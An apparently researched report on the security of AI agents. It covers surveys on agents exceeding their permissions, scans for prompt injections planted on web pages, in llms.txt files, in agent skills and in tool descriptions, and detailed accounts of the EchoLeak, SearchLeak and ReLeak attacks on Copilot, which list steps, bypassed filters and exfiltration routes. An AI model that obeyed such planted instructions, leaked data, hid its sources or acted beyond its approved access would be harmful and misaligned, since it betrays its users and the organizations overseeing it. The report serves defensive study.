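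In the October survey, 70% of the 1,100 respondents said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). A company that had stopped checking one minor action could have said yes, so this doesn't mean that 70% have given up human approval altogether. About three in ten would let an agent change a live system or run a security investigation with nobody checking its work. About a quarter reported that AI had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that it had accessed data it should not have seen or taken an action nobody had approved.

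Most respondents also considered it more important to limit AI's access than to foresee every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, thinks companies put off defining permissions because they don't want to disrupt a useful agent. He says they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but rarely do. This would also help explain why agents keep excess access at companies that know about the risk.

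SANS found that 73% of organizations use AI agents or automations that need credentials. This category includes ordinary scripts, so the share that uses AI agents may be lower. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* reports that no single safeguard, such as approvals, sandboxes or audit trails, was used by more than 40% of organizations. Different organizations may use different safeguards, so the share with at least one may be higher than 40%.

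### Confidence and what the records show

In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. So at least 61% were confident even though their organization did not limit new agents this way. Some of these organizations may have reduced the access later, but 38% of respondents described broad standing access with only periodic reviews.

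About 47% of the organizations surveyed had no automated central inventory of their agents, and 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* adds that only 54.5% required a unique identity for every agent and enforced the rule. Some of the third of respondents who knew of no out-of-scope action may therefore have missed one.

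Estimates of how fast companies respond have the same weakness. In the EMA survey, 32% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% said they needed hours and manual work. In a survey by Akeyless, which sells software for managing secrets, the reported average time to detect a compromised agent was 14 hours, and containing and repairing the damage took nearly a week. The detection average can't include compromises that nobody has detected.

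Fewer survey respondents claim visibility when the question sets a stricter standard. In the October survey, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Rubrik Zero Labs' *The State of the Agent* (2026), a report by the data security company Rubrik, is based partly on a survey of 1,625 IT and security leaders. Only 23% of them claimed full visibility of the agents in their systems, and IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* notes that Rubrik considered even this figure too high.

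In the survey for Token Security, 68% of the 418 respondents said they had strong visibility of their agents, while 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year, according to IT Brief UK's *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (2026). At least half must have given both answers. Some may have felt confident because they had just found the missing agents. The 82% is also partly evidence that discovery works, since a company that never looked would have had nothing to report. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the same research found gaps in how companies retire agents, which fits the large numbers of idle agents in the logs.

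Help Net Security's article on the 109:1 ratio reports that executives believe their companies enforce least privilege, while security practitioners disagree. This may be because, as the article explains, executives think mainly of employees' access and overlook the accounts that software uses. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) found a similar blind spot. Although 90% of respondents admitted to some gap in their view of identities, only 21% reported one in AI-related environments, compared with 51% for cloud infrastructure. Delinea, which sells identity security software, suspects that respondents underestimate the risk from agents because they have incomplete information.

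The logs from Arrakis and Token Security suggest that such confidence is often misplaced, but the logs and surveys cover different companies. To test this directly, researchers could ask administrators to list their agents and the access each one needs, then scan the same systems and compare the results. Harrow Lamps could do this in an afternoon. Its administrator would probably list the support assistant and the customer database but might forget that support-bot can also read the payroll exports.

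## How common planted instructions are on the web and in agent add-ons

An exposure path does harm only if someone plants an instruction at its outside end. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how often this happens on public web pages. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supplied 1.2 billion pages from 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Censys and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, added servers that ordinary web crawlers may miss.

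The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and its variations. Many matches came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection, so they grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl (43%) as instructions, on 9,676 pages (about eight per million) across 285 hosts. Adding results from Censys and Shodan raised the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for these two sources because they retrieved only results that contained the phrases.

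A few site owners account for many of the pages. One template, an instruction to tell a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Of the 363 templates in the full collection, 54 accounted for 95% of the instructions. The most common template is a request for a series of random numbers. A simple phrase filter would therefore catch most of these instructions, partly because the researchers used familiar phrases to find them. Their search could miss unusual wording, other languages and text inside images.

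### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim, and some instructions had more than one aim. The last column below divides the number of pages from all three sources by the 1.2 billion pages in Common Crawl, so it gives an upper limit on the rate the scan found in Common Crawl.

| Aim | Pages | Hosts | Pages per million, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it write nonsense | 7,311 | 1,864 | 6.1 |
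| Run a harmful command (part of the row above) | 141 | 24 | 0.12 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 3,358 | 1,795 | 2.8 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 2,356 | 245 | 2.0 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 1,460 | 121 | 1.2 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,257 | 139 | 1.0 |
| Promote a job candidate (part of the row above) | 40 | 23 | 0.03 |
| Steal data | 10 | 10 | 0.008 |

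Most of these instructions would at worst spoil a summary. Attempts to steal data appeared on at most one page in 120 million, and most of those were only meant to make a model reveal its operator's instructions. Text aimed at job screeners was also rare, but a web archive would contain few résumés because most are private. Some employers use the same technique on applicants, hiding instructions in application forms to catch anyone who lets an AI agent fill them in.

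Google also searched Common Crawl by phrase matching, then had its Gemini model sort the matches and human reviewers check them. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results, guidance for AI summaries and text meant to keep agents away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The number of cases Google classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, and a rise from 25 cases to 33 would also be 32%.

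Some planted text is clearly criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two cases found by the security vendor Zscaler. In one, a fake documentation page for a Python library told coding agents to fix an error by paying $3 in cryptocurrency for a license key. In the other, a copy of the cryptocurrency service DeBank told agents to treat it as the genuine site and rank it first. In Zscaler's own test, four of 26 models made the payment, but the article reports no payment by a real user's agent.

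The attackers had also pushed both sites up in search results. An agent looking for help with a coding error reads search results rather than random pages, so its chance of reaching such a site may be far higher than the rate per million.

### Headers and llms.txt files

A web server sends HTTP headers along with each page. Browsers don't display them, but an agent's tools may pass them to the model. About half of the planted instructions confirmed by Khodayari and colleagues were in headers.

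*Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the agent-security vendor Signals Corps, examined 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 collection. Headers on 7,959 sites addressed AI systems, but 7,271 of those sites only pointed agents to another resource, such as a file describing the site. Only 30 sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A detector that relied on header names would also have flagged 910 sites whose headers had nothing to do with AI agents.

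Thirty sites in 217 million responses is one site per 7 million. This rate can't be compared directly with eight pages per million because it counts sites, not pages. Khodayari and colleagues' rate by site is one host per 4 million Common Crawl pages, and they searched page text as well as headers.

Most of the pointers led to a file called llms.txt, a proposed convention for describing a website's contents to language models. Signals Corps read these files on 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two, or about 18 per million sites. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers 584,107 files and comes from a group that doesn't sell agent security. Its software gave ten files the highest severity rating, but only four contained real injections, or about seven per million files. One was a security researcher's test, one asked the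 reader to become a catgirl, one was a joke about crawler logs, and one told the model to bark like a dog and load another file. The false alarms included an engineer's blog about how language models work.

The difference between these rates means little because they are based on only two and four cases. Promotional instructions were much more common. Common Crawl found 102 files with instructions such as always recommending the company's product, about 25 times the number of real injections. Most llms.txt files may also go unread. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of the llms.txt files on domains using Ahrefs' web analytics had received no requests.

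### Agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. Installing one typically gives it all the user's rights on the computer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and checked them in three steps:

1. Pattern matching, with help from a language model that read the written instructions, flagged 4,287 skills.
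2. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container with fake credentials inside. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside server.
3. Two researchers reviewed the 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious.

That is 0.16% of the collection, or about 1,600 per million. One attacker published more than half of the malicious add-ons. The researchers classed 110 as data thieves, which download and run outside code and usually collect credentials. Another 16 tried to override the agent's instructions, and eight did both. The written instructions contained 84% of the malicious elements, so a scanner that read only the scripts would have missed most of them.

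The true number is probably higher than 157, because each container could run for only 60 seconds. The researchers reviewed 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that sample is typical, they missed about 80 in total. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that the short run had not set off. If even a small share of those skills would have done harm, 157 is a serious undercount.

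Other published shares are much higher. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, cites the security company Bitdefender's early scan of skills for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier academic study and a scan by Cisco.

| What the scan counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Matches for potentially risky patterns, earlier study | 26.1% |
| Malicious payloads in OpenClaw skills, Bitdefender | About 17% |
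| Skills rated critical, Cisco | 10.7% |
| Skills flagged in step 1, Liu and colleagues | 4.4% |
| Skills confirmed as malicious, Liu and colleagues | 0.16% |

Most of these scans counted suspicious patterns, which harmless skills often contain. Bitdefender did report malicious payloads, but its 17% figure comes from the first few weeks after OpenClaw's release. ClawHub, the registry for these skills, has since begun blocking releases it judges malicious, so that figure is a poor guide to what a user would find there now. Signals Corps scanned 81,535 ClawHub skills after that change, in research published in September 2026.

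*Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes a small test at the company Workloft of Nvidia's pattern scanner, SkillSpector, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. Alfred and Bob read all 276 findings rated high or critical and found nothing malicious. Seven findings pointed to real weaknesses, such as overly broad settings, and the other 269 were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted "ignore previous instructions" to warn agents about it. The scanner also blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the pair had planted, so it was useful as a check before installation if someone had time to read the alerts.

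### Tool servers

A model reads the description of each tool on an MCP server, and an attacker can plant instructions there without putting anything malicious in the code. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries. They extracted tools from about 31,000 entries in four of the registries and found suspicious descriptions in 18 entries, or about 580 per million. Most of the 18 were demonstrations, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. In five, the description contained an instruction to use another tool, apparently because the developer didn't realize that this could cause wrong calls.

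Li and Gao also searched for leaked keys in 5,659 sample configurations on one registry. They found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. An attacker with one of these tokens could have added hostile instructions to a server that people already trusted. When they repeated the search later, they found only one token, which had expired.

Exploitable weaknesses are far more common than planted text. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found that 27.2% of MCP servers had at least one exploitable tool. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) examined 10,121 servers and reported 27,123 findings, mostly about what attackers could do with the code or with a chain of tools. Sandbox tests confirmed 124 of 150 sampled findings. Combining these results with Li and Gao's 18 descriptions would greatly exaggerate the number of attacks.

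Most of these studies analyze published code. *Exposed by Design* (2026) identifies only one earlier large study of live servers, which covered 7,973 servers and found that most lacked OAuth credentials. A server with a harmless description in a registry could also change that description after a user approves the server, and a single scan would miss the change.

### What the scans miss

None of these scans covered email, private documents, support tickets or chat messages, and Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Email is the most direct way to reach Harrow Lamps' assistant, so an attacker who wants the company's customer records has no reason to put the instruction on a public page and hope the assistant finds it.

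A website that can recognize bots can also show hostile text only to agents and send Common Crawl's crawler a clean page. Andrews found 139 sites with a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, though this doesn't show that any of them changed their pages for bots.

The scans also don't show whether any agent obeyed the instructions. Khodayari and colleagues tested a sample of them on 13 models, which followed them in under 2% of runs, but the only task was to summarize a page. Pluto's low count of hijacked agents doesn't settle the question either. Counting the agents that obeyed would require their records, matched to the pages they had read.

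### Why external sources need different ratings

The path search described earlier labels every outside source "untrusted", which is reasonable for finding paths but poor for ranking them. Suppose an agent at Harrow Lamps read 1,000 randomly chosen web pages a day. At the rate found in Common Crawl, it would encounter about three planted instructions a year, and an attempt to steal data less than once in 300 years. If employees installed 50 randomly chosen skills, the chance that at least one was malicious would be about 8%, using the confirmed rate of 0.16%. A malicious skill could also run code immediately, while an instruction on a web page would work only if the model followed it.

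Planted instructions are about as rare on web pages as malicious emails are in the earlier base-rate example, so if a classifier with the same error rates scanned random pages, almost all of its alerts would be false alarms.

A more useful rating would reflect who can write to a source and whether they can target a particular company. In Common Crawl, site operators had planted 81% of the instructions. Another 18% were in content that others had supplied, such as job listings, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. A parcel carrier's tracking page normally contains only the carrier's own text, so it is a less likely source of attacks than a forum or an unfamiliar site that ranks high in a search. Anyone can write to the help mailbox and address the assistant directly, so Harrow Lamps should rank the theft path from the mailbox above the one from carriers' sites, even though public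 scans cannot show how many hostile emails to expect.

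## Incident reports and whether discovery tools would have helped

Six published incidents from 2025 and 2026, all involving AI systems or credentials connected to them, can help show whether a scan beforehand would have reported the problem and whether acting on the report would have prevented the harm. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak are flaws that researchers demonstrated in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with no known victims. The Salesloft Drift theft was a criminal attack that reached hundreds of companies. The other two are a software fault and a key that a developer left publicly accessible.

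| Case | What someone could reach | Whose access | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Chats, emails and files in Copilot's context | The employee's, through Copilot | None |
| SearchLeak, 2026 | Emails, meetings and files | The employee's, through Copilot | None |
| ReLeak, 2026 | Confidential data the employee could open | The employee's, through Copilot | None |
| Confidential-email fault, 2026 | Labeled emails in two folders | The employee's, through Copilot | No outsiders involved |
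| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Customer records and support cases | The Drift application's | Potentially over 700 organizations |
| xAI key, 2025 | At least 60 private AI models | An API key's | None reported |

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) let an outsider steal data from Copilot by sending one email. The finders' own account is Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. The attack worked in four steps:

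1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and a Microsoft service passes the request on to the attacker's server with the data in it.

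The employee does not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker can make retrieval more likely by writing a long email that covers many subjects staff might ask about, such as onboarding and leave. Microsoft had several controls that should have interrupted the attack:

| Control | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A classifier for injected instructions | The email read like a request to a human and never mentioned AI |
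| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links and images |
| A list of sites that could supply images | The list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address |
| Citation of sources in answers | The email told Copilot not to mention it |

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the finders reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both disclosed it publicly in June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* notes that Microsoft reported no exploitation by real attackers in its disclosure. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here refers to a product that companies were using, not to an attack on one of them.

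Suppose Harrow Lamps had used Copilot in early 2025 and run the path search described earlier. The search would have found an untrusted source, since any stranger can email an employee, and many sensitive stores. It would have found no exit, because Copilot could not send email on its own and, as far as any customer could tell, Microsoft removed outside links and restricted images. With one part of the lethal trifecta missing, the search would have reported no theft paths. An exit did exist, but only because of mistakes inside Microsoft's product, which a customer's scanner couldn't examine.

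According to Ravia, the finders knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. A scan could still have reduced the loss. In the earlier example, Harrow Lamps had 150 sensitive files open to every employee. If it had restricted them to staff who needed them, an email to a warehouse worker could no longer have extracted them, although an email to the payroll clerk could still have extracted the payroll files, which the clerk needs.

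Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that reaches protected data through a more privileged one, which is Hardy's confused deputy problem. Reddy and Gujral propose marking text from outside the company so that the model gives it no authority, and argue that strict separation could have blocked EchoLeak. Marking alone would probably not be enough, since Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting, which also marks untrusted text.

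### SearchLeak

In SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), the planted instruction arrived in a link. Copilot's enterprise search page accepts a search request in its web address, so a link can open the page with a search already filled in. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports that Copilot treated this text as instructions. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot would search their mailbox and put what it found into an image address.

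Two more controls then failed. Copilot sanitized each answer only after finishing it, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the image by then. The page also allowed images only from approved sites, but these included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which would fetch an image from any address on request. Bing therefore carried the data to the attacker's server, much as the Teams service had in EchoLeak.

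Varonis, which sells data security software, demonstrated the theft by stealing the title of an email containing a security code. The same method could reach meeting details, documents and anything else the employee could open. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw as fixed and not exploited, with no action needed from customers.

A path search would have done worse here than with EchoLeak, because it looks for content that an assistant reads, such as mailboxes and web pages, and few inventories would list links an employee might click as a source of instructions. Anti-phishing filters were also little help, since the link led to a genuine Microsoft site. Cutting excess permissions would have protected overshared files but not the emailed security codes, because people need access to their own mail.

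Varonis advises companies to watch for Copilot search links that contain code or instructions about images. This runtime monitoring could detect an attempt if the company records which links its staff open. Varonis also recommends checking whether any approved site will fetch addresses on request. Only Microsoft can do this for Copilot's own page, but a company that builds its own assistant could include the check in a posture scan.

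Severity scores would have given customers little help in ranking these flaws. Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" but scored it 6.5 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which counts as medium. EchoLeak, which could expose much the same data, scored 9.3. SearchLeak's score is lower partly because the victim has to click.

### ReLeak and the option to exclude outside email

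On December 3, 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, published three more ways to steal data through Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes all three as requiring no click. Each begins with an unread email that Copilot retrieves while answering an employee's question. They differ in how the data leaves:

| Exit | How it worked | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
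| Images | The browser loaded an image through Bing, which passed the data on | November 15 |
| Generated files | Copilot saved a document containing a link, and Microsoft's servers followed the link while processing the file | November 11 |
| Code interpreter | Copilot ran code that escaped its network restrictions and sent the data directly | September 17 |

Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email") that the generated files leaked data between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened them. An employee who watched Copilot's answer closely would have seen no sign of the leak.

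The code interpreter is the most awkward case for a discovery tool because, as Antipov points out, Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that such an environment has no network traffic in or out. A tool that relied on the documentation would have recorded no way for data to leave and rated the assistant too highly. The image route also resembles the one in SearchLeak, which Microsoft had announced as fixed in June.

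Cato's researchers ran adaptive attacks with help from AI agents, which wrote test cases, analyzed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three attack chains. Cato knew of no affected customers.

Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so the last fix came 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of the problem. Customers could not have repaired the exits during that time, but a new setting in Microsoft Purview could have removed the source. *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes the setting, which was available as a preview by late August. An administrator creates a DLP policy for email from outside the organization, and Copilot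 then cannot cite those messages, summarize them or use them in an answer.

The policy checks the sender's domain against the company's own list of domains and does not inspect the content. An attacker therefore can't get around it by rewording the email, as EchoLeak did to get past Microsoft's classifier. The policy also doesn't depend on a complete list of the routes by which data can leave Copilot, since open routes don't matter if the hostile email never reaches it. To close those routes instead, Microsoft would have had to know about the Teams service, Bing, the generated files and the code interpreter.

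If the policy works as described, it would have stopped the ReLeak emails, and EchoLeak too if the policy had existed in early 2025. It would not have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions arrived in a link. It would also miss an email from a colleague's hijacked account, and presumably a hostile message that a colleague forwarded, because the sender's domain would be the company's own.

The policy would make Copilot less useful to employees who deal with the public. At Harrow Lamps, a salesperson could no longer ask Copilot what a supplier had quoted or which customers were waiting for a reply. Asböck shows that Copilot notifies users when a policy has restricted information, so they would know why the answer was incomplete. An administrator can choose which employees the policy covers, so Harrow Lamps might exempt the sales staff and apply it to the payroll clerk, who gets little outside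 mail and can open the most sensitive files. The setting is off by default, and Microsoft plans to make it generally available in February 2027.

A scan could usefully report that this setting is off. The path search couldn't have found the exits in ReLeak, but it would still have helped if it had reported the combination of outside email and sensitive files without requiring proof of an exit. This would produce many more alerts, since nearly every company that uses Copilot has that combination.

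### A policy that did not work as configured

The Purview setting works only if Copilot applies it. In February 2026, Microsoft admitted that a code error had let Copilot Chat pick up confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders despite similar policies. Microsoft said the error gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see.

By that account, the fault was much less serious than a theft, because Copilot had used an employee's own access to summarize that employee's own emails. Still, companies often exclude labeled material from AI processing because of a contract or regulation, and the fault broke that restriction whether or not anyone else saw the summary.

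A posture scan would have shown no faults, because the emails had labels, the policy was active and covered Copilot, and there was no excess permission to remove. An administrator who followed every recommendation would still have had the problem, which only a test of Copilot's behavior could have revealed.

Harrow Lamps could easily set up such a test by putting an invented word in a few labeled emails, waiting for the new DLP policy to take effect, and then asking Copilot about the word. If Copilot summarized an email, the policy would not be working. A test using only inbox emails would have passed while drafts and sent messages were still exposed, so the company would need a test email in each folder. It would also have to repeat the test regularly, because any vendor update can introduce a fault.

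### Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belonged to Salesloft, a sales software company. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, by granting Drift an OAuth token. In August 2025, attackers stole these tokens and used them to copy data from the companies' Salesforce accounts.

Google's threat intelligence group, which investigated the theft, said it ran from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers exported records such as accounts and support cases, then searched them for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20. Google said more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

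The attackers held the same credentials as Drift's software, so they didn't need to trick its model and used no prompt injection. Even a perfect injection classifier would have made no difference.

A discovery tool could have helped a Drift customer by listing Drift among the connected applications, along with the scope of its token. It would probably not have flagged the account as stale, since many companies used Drift every day. But comparing the token's scope with Drift's purpose might have led an administrator to ask why a tool for sales conversations could read support cases. If the administrator had removed that access, the attackers could not have used Drift's token to copy the cases.

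Sensitive data in those support cases was a separate problem. Customers often paste a key or a log file into a support request, and it stays there after the problem is solved. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, searched its stolen data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them. The same search a month earlier would have found any tokens already there, and Cloudflare could have removed them before anyone copied the data. A secret scanner limited to source code would have missed them.

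The best evidence that a control would have worked comes from Okta, an identity software company that also used Drift. Attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. A posture scan can report that an application's token works from any address, and a company that acted on that finding could have blocked the same attempt. This restriction works only if the vendor uses a known set of addresses, and it would not have stopped attackers who sent their requests from Drift's servers.

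Customers had no way to scan Salesloft's GitHub account, where the theft began. Salesloft later reported that the attackers had been in the account between March and June 2025, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. A regular inventory of Salesloft's user accounts might have revealed the guest months before the theft, if someone had checked who it was.

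### A key that a scanner found

A developer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published code on GitHub that contained a working API key, which a detection tool found. According to the security journalist Brian Krebs, the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of which appeared to have been made for work at SpaceX and Tesla. Krebs did not report any misuse of the key.

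GitGuardian's scanner found the key, and the company alerted the developer on March 2, 2025. The key still worked on April 30, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The code disappeared from GitHub soon afterward.

GitGuardian detected the leak early and correctly, but this did not end the exposure. It had sent its first alert to the person who made the mistake, and apparently nobody else at xAI knew about it. A company can reduce this problem by sending alerts to a team with authority to revoke keys, and by setting a deadline. Deleting the code is not enough, because anyone could have copied the key while it was public.

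A short expiry date would have helped even if everyone had ignored the alert. A seven-day key created on or before the day of the alert would have stopped working by March 9. Before the developer published anything, a scan of xAI's own accounts could have found that the key lacked a short expiry date.

### Limits of incident reports

Even if a scan would have reported the cause of an incident, the finding would have been one of many before the incident happened. Suppose Harrow Lamps receives 300 findings and has time to fix 30. If the ranking doesn't help predict which weakness an attacker will use, there is a 10% chance that the weakness is among those 30. A fair test of whether a tool would have helped requires its report from before the incident, including the ranking, and none of the public accounts of these cases includes one.

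The published cases are also a biased selection. Four of the six concern Microsoft 365 Copilot, which probably reflects how many people use it and how closely researchers study it. Cato, Varonis and GitGuardian all sell products related to the problems they found, so they have a reason to publicize those problems. Companies that suffer a theft may have good reason to keep quiet unless a law requires disclosure, and they can't report thefts they never detect.

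Flaws that researchers eventually publish can stay secret for months. UNU describes CoSnitch, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025. Microsoft disclosed it on August 18, 2026, the day it released a fix. Claims that nobody exploited a flaw mostly come from the vendor or whoever found it, and outsiders can't check them. An EchoLeak attack would have sent stolen data through a Microsoft service, so Microsoft may have had useful logs, but it is hard to know how complete they were.

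The largest gap is that nobody counts the incidents tools prevent. If an administrator removes an unnecessary permission, the attack that would have used it leaves no record. Okta's case is unusual because the attackers tried the token and the refusal was visible.

Without such a count, a list of breached companies can give the wrong impression of a tool. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 companies use a discovery tool:

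| | Companies | Breached in a year | Share breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Without the tool | 100 | 5 | 5% |

Companies with the tool had less than a quarter of the breach rate of companies without it. A reader of incident reports might still conclude that the tool was useless, because two-thirds of the breached companies had it. The lower rate would not prove that the tool prevented breaches, because a vendor's customers are not typical companies. To test that, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without the tool, or introduce it at randomly chosen companies first, and count the breaches in both groups.

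## Tests of commercial products in use

A DSPM product with an accurate classifier can still miss data in a folder it never scanned, or report a real problem that nobody fixes. Judging the whole product requires running it on a company's systems and checking whether the company fixes the problems it reports. No public, independent test appears to do this for several DSPM products on the same labeled data and give each one's precision and recall. The same is true of AI posture tools and tools for managing non-human identities.

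Such tests exist for other security software. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) describes an independent laboratory test of endpoint detection products, which watch computers for signs of an attack. The laboratory ran a 14-step attack and checked what each product detected. According to AAP's *Nine Enterprise Security Solutions Certified in AV-Comparatives 2026 EDR Detection Validation Test*, the laboratory also carried out harmless administrative work to see how many needless alerts the products raised.

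The nearest equivalent for data tools is a hands-on comparison of six DLP products on the website AIMultiple, whose customers include vendors. In *DLP Review*, Hafa tested the products over a month and counted how many of 17 features each had. The counts are a poor guide to accuracy. Teramind's product had 14 of the features, but Hafa found that it could not tell confidential data from other data and that its USB rule also blocked harmless files. Acronis's product had only six but correctly classified confidential files being copied to USB drives, although it failed to block emails containing confidential data.

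### Vendors' accuracy claims

Forrester's *What To Know When Evaluating Sensitive Data Discovery And Classification Solutions* notes that vendors commonly claim accuracy above 95%, and advises buyers to ask how much tuning that accuracy required. Cyera, a DSPM vendor, claims precision of at least 95% but does not describe a test set. Its *Enriched Classification* reports 98% at one customer, the car retailer Carvana. Golani's *False Positives Are Killing Your DSPM Program* (2026) claims that Sentra's product has the highest accuracy but gives no figure. It also advises buyers not to rely on vendors' promises.

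Precision depends on how common sensitive files are, so a figure from one company's files may not apply to another's. A tool with 95% precision where one file in five is sensitive would have only about 43% precision where one in 100 is, even if its error rates stayed the same.

Some vendors pay an outside laboratory to test their products. Spirion's *Find data wherever it lives with results you can rely on* calls the company's 98.5% accuracy "the best in the business" and cites a study that Spirion commissioned. Tolly's *Spirion Data Discovery Accuracy Evaluation* reports the 98.5% figure for 200 documents, after less than four hours of configuration and tuning. The test did not compare Spirion with its competitors. If the engineers tuned the product on the same 200 documents they used to score it, the figure would be too high for new documents.

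IBM commissioned a more detailed test. Tolly's *Sensitive Data Discovery and Classification at Scale* (2024) gives enough information to compare the main claims with what the testers did in October 2023:

| Main claim | What the test involved |
|---|---|
| 98.6% accuracy on a database | The product found 37,468 of 38,000 sensitive cells |
| 100% accuracy on text files | It found all 1,000 records in 200 files, each with a header naming the identifier it was looking for |
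| Initial scan of 60 million database rows in 25 seconds | It read the column names and about 30 rows of data; a full scan took 23 minutes |
| Scan of close to 1 TB of files | About 150 GB was in file types it supported, and 820 GB was not |

The "accuracy" in this test is recall, the share of sensitive cells that the product flagged. A tool that flagged every cell would have scored 100%. The database table also had 62 columns without sensitive headings, or 62,000 cells, and Tolly did not report how many of them the product flagged. If IBM's product had flagged 10% of those 62,000 cells, about 14% of its alerts would have been false. IBM also supplied the data for the large-scale speed tests, and Tolly did not review it in depth.

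### What rankings and reviews measure

Analyst firms publish the best-known comparisons. Forrester's Wave for data discovery products, from the second quarter of 2026, rates vendors on 15 criteria for their current product and seven for strategy, and considers customer feedback. Cyera emphasizes in its announcement of the results that it had the highest strategy score, with top marks for vision, innovation, adoption and roadmap. These criteria may help a buyer judge whether a vendor will keep up with the market, but they don't measure how many sensitive files the product misses. Forrester recommends testing classification in a trial.

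Customer reviews are better evidence of what a product is like to use than of how much it detects. Gartner Peer Insights describes its reviews as the opinions of individual users. One reviewer praised Forcepoint's DSPM product for finding databases that the security team hadn't known about. Customers can report such finds and complain about false alarms, but they usually can't tell what the product missed.

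Most other buying advice comes from vendors. According to DSPM Software's *The Data You Trust Is the Data You Haven't Classified*, a buyer's first search will turn up articles in which each vendor ranks itself in the top three. The site describes itself as independent, but it names no author, so readers can't easily check that claim.

### Hands-on tests of Microsoft Purview

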